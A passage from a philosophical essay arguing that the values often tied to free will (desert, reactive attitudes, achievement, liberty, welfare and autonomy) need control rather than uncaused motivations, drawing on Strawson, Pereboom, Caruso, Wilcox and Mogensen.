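The two conditions use different words because someone can track rightness without doing everything that is permitted or only what is mandatory. Someone who gives to one of two equally good charities, when either gift is permitted, might just as easily have chosen the other. It would be unreasonable to say that she fails to track rightness because she did not give to both. If one gift is mandatory, she also does not fail if she would have made it when it was merely permitted. Nozick also took motives into account. Someone may do his duty after careful thought, although he would have done the same thing if it had been wrong, because its morality would not have occurred to him. Berker therefore suggests asking what he would have done if he had considered the action from the same motive.

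Ines gives a patient a painkiller at eight o'clock because he is in pain and a dose is due. If his chart had shown that another dose would be dangerous, she would have withheld it. A dispenser that releases a pill at eight every evening gives the right dose tonight, but it would have released the pill even if it were dangerous. Even if determinism is true, Ines's action tracks rightness, unlike the dispenser's. Tracking, like reasons-responsiveness, depends on what she would have done if the facts had been different.

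Nozick conceded that the ability to track rightness is something we might be happy to have, but that it isn't free will. Berker agrees, since it would be strange if only right actions could be free. He thinks the theory is better understood as an account of what makes a right action morally praiseworthy. Whether we call this ability freedom matters little for step (6), because a cogwheel cannot track rightness, we have good reason to value people who do, and they don't need uncaused motivations to do it.

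### Huxley's clock

If what matters is reliably doing right, it might not matter how we come to do it. The English biologist T. H. Huxley cheerfully accepted this conclusion in *On Descartes' "Discourse Touching the Method of Using One's Reason Rightly"*, an 1870 address to the Cambridge Young Men's Christian Association. He said that if a great Power would make him "always think what is true and do what is right", he would agree to be turned into a sort of clock and wound up every morning. He added, "The only freedom I care about is the freedom to do right."

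In *Professor Huxley as a Machine*, a reply in The Spectator that April, Hutton called this a poor bargain. He argued that giving up the freedom to do wrong means giving up all freedom, since clockwork is meant to leave the clock no alternative. He compared a wound-up Huxley's right answers to a sneeze that expels dust and to iron filings drawn to a magnet. He also argued that people sacrifice themselves only if they could have avoided it. We can rely on the sun to return more confidently than on anyone to do right, he argued, but we do not trust it as we trust a friend, because we do not think it is free.

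Hutton is right that we would lose something if we produced truths the way we sneeze. In his examples, nobody thinks about what is true or right. If Huxley's Power worked this way, Huxley would have no control over his answers, and they would be his only in the sense that a sneeze is his. But the Power could instead keep its side of the bargain by clearing away his tiredness, vanity and prejudice every morning, so that he noticed what mattered, and then leaving the thinking to him. Many people would accept that, and might compare it to a good night's sleep.

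In both versions, something outside Huxley makes him what he is each day. If only the first repels us, it must be because he has lost control, not because of where his motivations came from. Hutton's point about friendship also fails to show that origin matters. We trust most the friends for whom betraying us is unthinkable, and we admire their loyalty all the more for that. The sun differs from these friends in having no concern for us.

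The better version is still uncomfortable because the Power could change its mind any morning, and Huxley would be at its mercy. This is a reason to want protection from other agents, but not from the past.

### Deserving praise and blame

Of the values that may depend on free will, desert most plausibly needs an ultimate source. Caruso (2018), in *Origination, Moral Responsibility, and Life-Hopes*, explains basic desert by imagining an all-knowing judge who did not necessarily create the people he judges. He rewards or punishes them after death, when doing so can no longer encourage or protect anyone. If he would still have reason to treat a kind person better than a cruel one, purely because of what they had done, both would have basic desert. Caruso, a free-will sceptic, denies that anyone does.

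The sceptic therefore gives up retribution, and with it the death penalty and other severe punishments. According to David Shoemaker's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pereboom would still allow the state to detain dangerous people, by analogy with quarantine. We may isolate a patient with a dangerous infection to protect ourselves, although she has done nothing to deserve it.

On this view, Ines also does not deserve credit for pulling the boy out of the canal, in the sense in which the imaginary judge could reward her for it. Giving up deserved credit may be harder to accept than giving up blame, because nobody suffers when we give too much credit. But the sceptic can still call the rescue brave, thank Ines and hope that others will copy her.

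Compatibilists think that control is enough for desert. The Professor Plum argument gives them a reason to reconsider, but not a conclusive one. Even if the sceptic is right, step (7) does not follow, because desert is only one of the things that agency might be good for. It would be strange to call Ines's ability to save a child worthless because she would not have deserved punishment for leaving him to drown.

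### Resentment, gratitude and love

Many people expect the damage to go beyond desert. Sommers (2005), in *Free Will Skepticism in Action*, reports that most philosophers regard life without free will as "bereft of dignity, respect, and many important kinds of love". P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, gave the best-known reason for thinking that determinism could not have this effect. He starts from how much other people's feelings towards us matter to us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Strawson calls feelings such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt "reactive attitudes".

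Suppose Ines's sister promises to meet her at the station and doesn't come. If her sister's car broke down, Ines has nothing to resent, but she still sees her sister as someone who can be kind or unkind. If her sister has developed dementia and no longer remembers promises, Ines will begin to see her differently. She may come to take what P. F. Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing her sister as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". She may still love or fear her sister, but she cannot really quarrel or reason with her.

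P. F. Strawson then asks whether accepting determinism would or should lead us to take the objective attitude to everyone. Determinism does not imply that everybody who hurts us was pushed or did not know what they were doing, and it cannot imply that everyone is psychologically abnormal. We sometimes take the objective attitude to ordinary people, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of dealing with them, but we can't keep it up for long. Strawson thinks it practically inconceivable that a theory could make us take it to everyone, which would leave us isolated from one another. If we could choose, he adds, it would be rational to decide by asking whether human life would be richer or poorer, and whether determinism was true would not affect the answer.

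He is right that we do not stop reasoning with a person just because we believe her behaviour has causes. His claim that our attitudes as a whole need no outside justification is a less convincing reply to the sceptic, who can criticise them from within. People already ask in their relationships whether their anger is fair, and a sceptic can argue that by this standard some of it isn't.

We could also keep some reactive attitudes and abandon others. In his introduction to *Free Will*, which reprints P. F. Strawson's essay, Watson suggests that someone might reject retribution and keep the rest. He also describes loathing an American Nazi he saw in a documentary, although he did not regard the man as someone he could have a moral conversation with. So we can be hostile to someone without treating them as a fellow member of the moral community.

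Pereboom proposes giving up resentment, indignation and guilt, because he thinks they include the belief that someone deserves to be the target of anger. In his view, disappointment, hurt feelings, sadness and regret can replace them. When Ines's sister simply forgets to come, Ines can tell her she is hurt, and her sister can be deeply sorry. Caruso admits we probably cannot prevent the flash of anger we feel when someone close to us wrongs us badly, but he thinks we can still refuse to nurse it or use it to justify harming anyone.

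In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shoemaker doubts that resentment includes any belief about desert, since sulking children resent their parents without thinking about what anyone deserves. He thinks anger is mainly a demand that the other person acknowledge what she did. If I secretly ruin someone who injured me, my anger is not satisfied, because she doesn't know why it happened. But a raised voice or a slammed door may be enough if she understands why I'm angry. If anger does not require retribution, it may not require basic desert either.

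He also points out that Pereboom's caution works better as an argument against punishment than against love. If we are unsure whether anyone deserves to suffer, it is safer to assume that nobody does. But gratitude and loving relationships are so valuable that, if we are unsure whether they rest on a mistake, it may be safer to keep them as they are.

Ines and her sister can both be wholly products of their upbringing and still have what they most want from each other. When her sister drives through the night to be with her, it matters to Ines that she came out of affection and not to impress their parents. It does not seem to matter whether her sister was the ultimate source of that affection. Relationships between adults do require control, because each person must be able to understand the other's complaint and change in response. Dementia damages a relationship by impairing this ability,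 which determinism need not do.

### Achievement and hope

The philosopher Ted Honderich is a determinist, but he says determinism has got him down in the past. Caruso explains that Honderich distinguishes two kinds of hope. One is the hope to get what we want by acting on desires we embrace, and determinism does not affect this hope. The other involves thinking that our future is open and that we can overcome our nature and circumstances, whatever they are. Honderich thinks this second hope collapses if we come to believe that the future consists only of "effects of effects".

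Following Pereboom, Caruso thinks that people who accept determinism can still have hopes. He gives the example of a man who wants to be a concert pianist but fears that stage fright will stop him. Determinism implies that the past has settled whether it will. But for all the man knows, he has another trait that will help him overcome his fear, and he can reasonably hope that he does. A patient waiting for a biopsy result likewise hopes that her lump is harmless, although that is already settled. The pianist has more reason than she does to act on his hope, because his efforts will help cause what happens.

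Caruso takes achievement to be reaching one's goals through effort, so a fully caused agent can achieve things. Pereboom likewise says that getting what one hoped for can be an achievement, though "in a diminished sense". Robert Kane, a libertarian, thinks we also want to deserve credit for what we achieve. Caruso replies with the example of Albert Einstein, who spent eight years arriving at general relativity. Einstein was a determinist who said "I claim credit for nothing" and compared human beings to dancers following an invisible player's tune. Yet the patience and curiosity that produced the theory were his, since they reflected what he cared about, even if he did not create them.

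Another of Caruso's arguments is weaker. He says that nobody would have blamed Einstein for failing to discover the theory, and takes this as a sign that achievement does not depend on deserving praise. But the absence of blame for failing is little evidence about credit for succeeding. Nobody blames a passer-by who cannot face jumping into a freezing canal, yet the person who jumps may still deserve praise.

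His better evidence, which he takes from Pereboom, is how people react to learning where their good qualities came from. Someone who believes she is honest because her parents raised her with love and skill seldom despairs. More often she feels lucky, and grateful to them. We also value beauty, intelligence and athletic talent, although nobody chooses them. If Ines is glad to be patient, learning that her stubbornness came from her grandmother will not necessarily make her less glad.

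Determinism takes something away from the pianist if he thought he deserved his success more than a classmate who gave up, and if deserving it requires being the ultimate source of what he does. But he can have the control that achievement requires, whatever caused his ambition. If a device in the piano had played the right notes for him, he would have achieved nothing, because his practice would have made no difference.

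### Running one's own life

Someone who cannot achieve much may still want to make her own decisions. Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, argues that liberty is good in itself for any agent, including those who cannot reflect on their desires. He defines liberty as having opportunities to choose without obstruction by other agents. He argues against the common view that an animal benefits from liberty only if it makes the animal's experiences better or satisfies more of its desires.

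Wilcox imagines Florence, a horse on a nature reserve with a devoted ranger. The ranger plans every minute of Florence's day so that she has all the food, exercise and company she wants. Her desires are satisfied, but she never decides anything. He thinks her life would be better, other things being equal, if she chose which meadow to run through and which horses to spend time with. But he also says that a freer horse would form more specific desires, such as wanting to swim in a particular lake. Perhaps Florence's life seems worse only because she misses the pleasure of satisfying such desires.

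His other example does not have this weakness. James, a severely autistic man in residential care, loves the game Jenga but sometimes insists on sitting alone, which gives him much less satisfaction. He also has a strong desire to do as he is told. His support worker gets him to play by saying that he must, and he enjoys himself more as a result. Wilcox thinks she wrongs him, although his desires are better satisfied. In the story she judges James's interests correctly, yet the objection to ordering him about remains, so it does not rest only on the worry that carers who override people usually judge their interests badly.

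One could reply that liberty matters for people because they have plans for their lives, and that animals have none. Wilcox compares two people who spend most days watching television or visiting friends, depending on their mood. One could make a life plan but never has, while the other cannot because of an intellectual disability. It seems arbitrary to say that only the first decides how to spend the day. Similarly, under Britain's Mental Capacity Act 2005, people who cannot make major decisions keep a legal right to make others. Wilcox accepts that we may stop agents from doing themselves serious harm when they do not understand the consequences.

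None of these cases depends on whether the agent's desires have causes. James's wish to sit alone and his wish to obey both have causes. The support worker takes away his liberty by overruling him. The events that gave him his preferences did not take it away, because they gave him a basis for choosing. The ranger leaves Florence no decisions to make, while a wild horse makes its own, led by its hunger and temperament. Running one's own life therefore requires some control, though much less than responsibility does, and it does not require the agent to be an ultimate source.

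### Faring well

If liberty is good for Florence in itself, how well a life goes depends partly on acting and not only on feeling. Delon generalises this idea in *Agential value*, the abstract of a 2023 conference paper. He proposes that some things are good for a subject because they promote its aims or involve exercising agency, as planning, exploring and playing do. On this view, a cat benefits from exploring a new garden as well as from the pleasure of being there.

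Delon concludes, more boldly, that a being with agency but no feelings could have welfare, and so moral status. He cites David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, imaginary conscious beings inspired by Star Trek, who think and pursue projects but feel no emotions. It seems wrong to imprison or kill them, but that could be wrong for reasons other than their welfare.

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, holds that nothing can be good for a being that cannot respond to it emotionally. He describes Stan, a lawyer who sincerely believes he would be better off in a small town near his family, but who becomes glum and struggles to get out of bed whenever he goes there. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him, because that life does not appeal to him emotionally. The argument is persuasive about Stan, who can be miserable, but it is less clear what it shows about a Vulcan,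 who never feels glum and might still see her life's work destroyed.

Their disagreement matters little for step (6), because people and cats both feel and act. Pleasure and relief from pain are good for an infant who controls almost nothing, so these goods require neither an ultimate source nor control. The goods of planning and exploring do require an agent that guides what it does, but nothing in Delon's examples requires that agent's curiosity to be uncaused. A kitten's curiosity, for example, is plainly caused, because the kitten inherited it from generations of hunters.

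### Mattering for one's own sake

According to Delon, having a welfare is enough for moral status. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, instead bases moral status on agency, which he defines as the capacity for intentional action. He argues that all agents have feelings and all creatures with feelings are agents. On the theory of pleasure he favours, enjoying the taste of a cherry means having a desire for that taste satisfied. A creature that enjoys things therefore has desires, and if it also has even simple beliefs about how to satisfy them, it can act for reasons. If he is right, his account covers the same animals as one based on feeling.

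This claim is demanding, since a newborn baby plainly feels pain but hardly seems to act for reasons yet. Whether or not Wilcox can explain this, we owe the baby protection from pain, even if she controls nothing.

We also owe competent adults respect. Mogensen uses Warren Quinn's distinction between the morality of humanity, which concerns others' welfare, and the morality of respect, which recognises rational agents' authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently. Suppose one of Ines's patients understands that he will die without an operation, thinks it over and refuses. Concern for his welfare may be a reason to operate, but respect for him is a reason not to.

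Mogensen explains what earns this respect by describing an imaginary individual, Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot, and listing conditions that together are enough to make her autonomous.

- She can decide what to do by rational reflection, and is not led blindly by impulse.
- Her judgements about what is good or right are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she responds to them appropriately.
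- She can find out what she needs to know about her options and their likely consequences.
- Her history is free of certain kinds of manipulation. For example, no values that she cannot shed and that determine what she does came to her through processes that bypassed her control over her own mind.

None of these conditions requires uncaused motivations. The condition about history comes closest, because it concerns where Artemis's values came from. But it excludes only particular causes, as compatibilists do when they excuse someone whose values psychologists replaced in her sleep. Artemis could meet all four conditions in a deterministic world, having learned her values from parents and friends and kept the ones that held up when she questioned them. Mogensen does not claim that the conditions are necessary, so someone might be autonomous without meeting all of them.

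Even if only the ultimate source of a life had authority over it, the surgeon who wanted to overrule Ines's patient would have no authority over his own life either, and he would still need a reason why his decision about the patient's body should count for more than the patient's own. Ines needs to know whether the patient understands the diagnosis and whether his son, who will inherit the house, has been pressing him to refuse, but she does not need to know whether the patient's reasons had causes.
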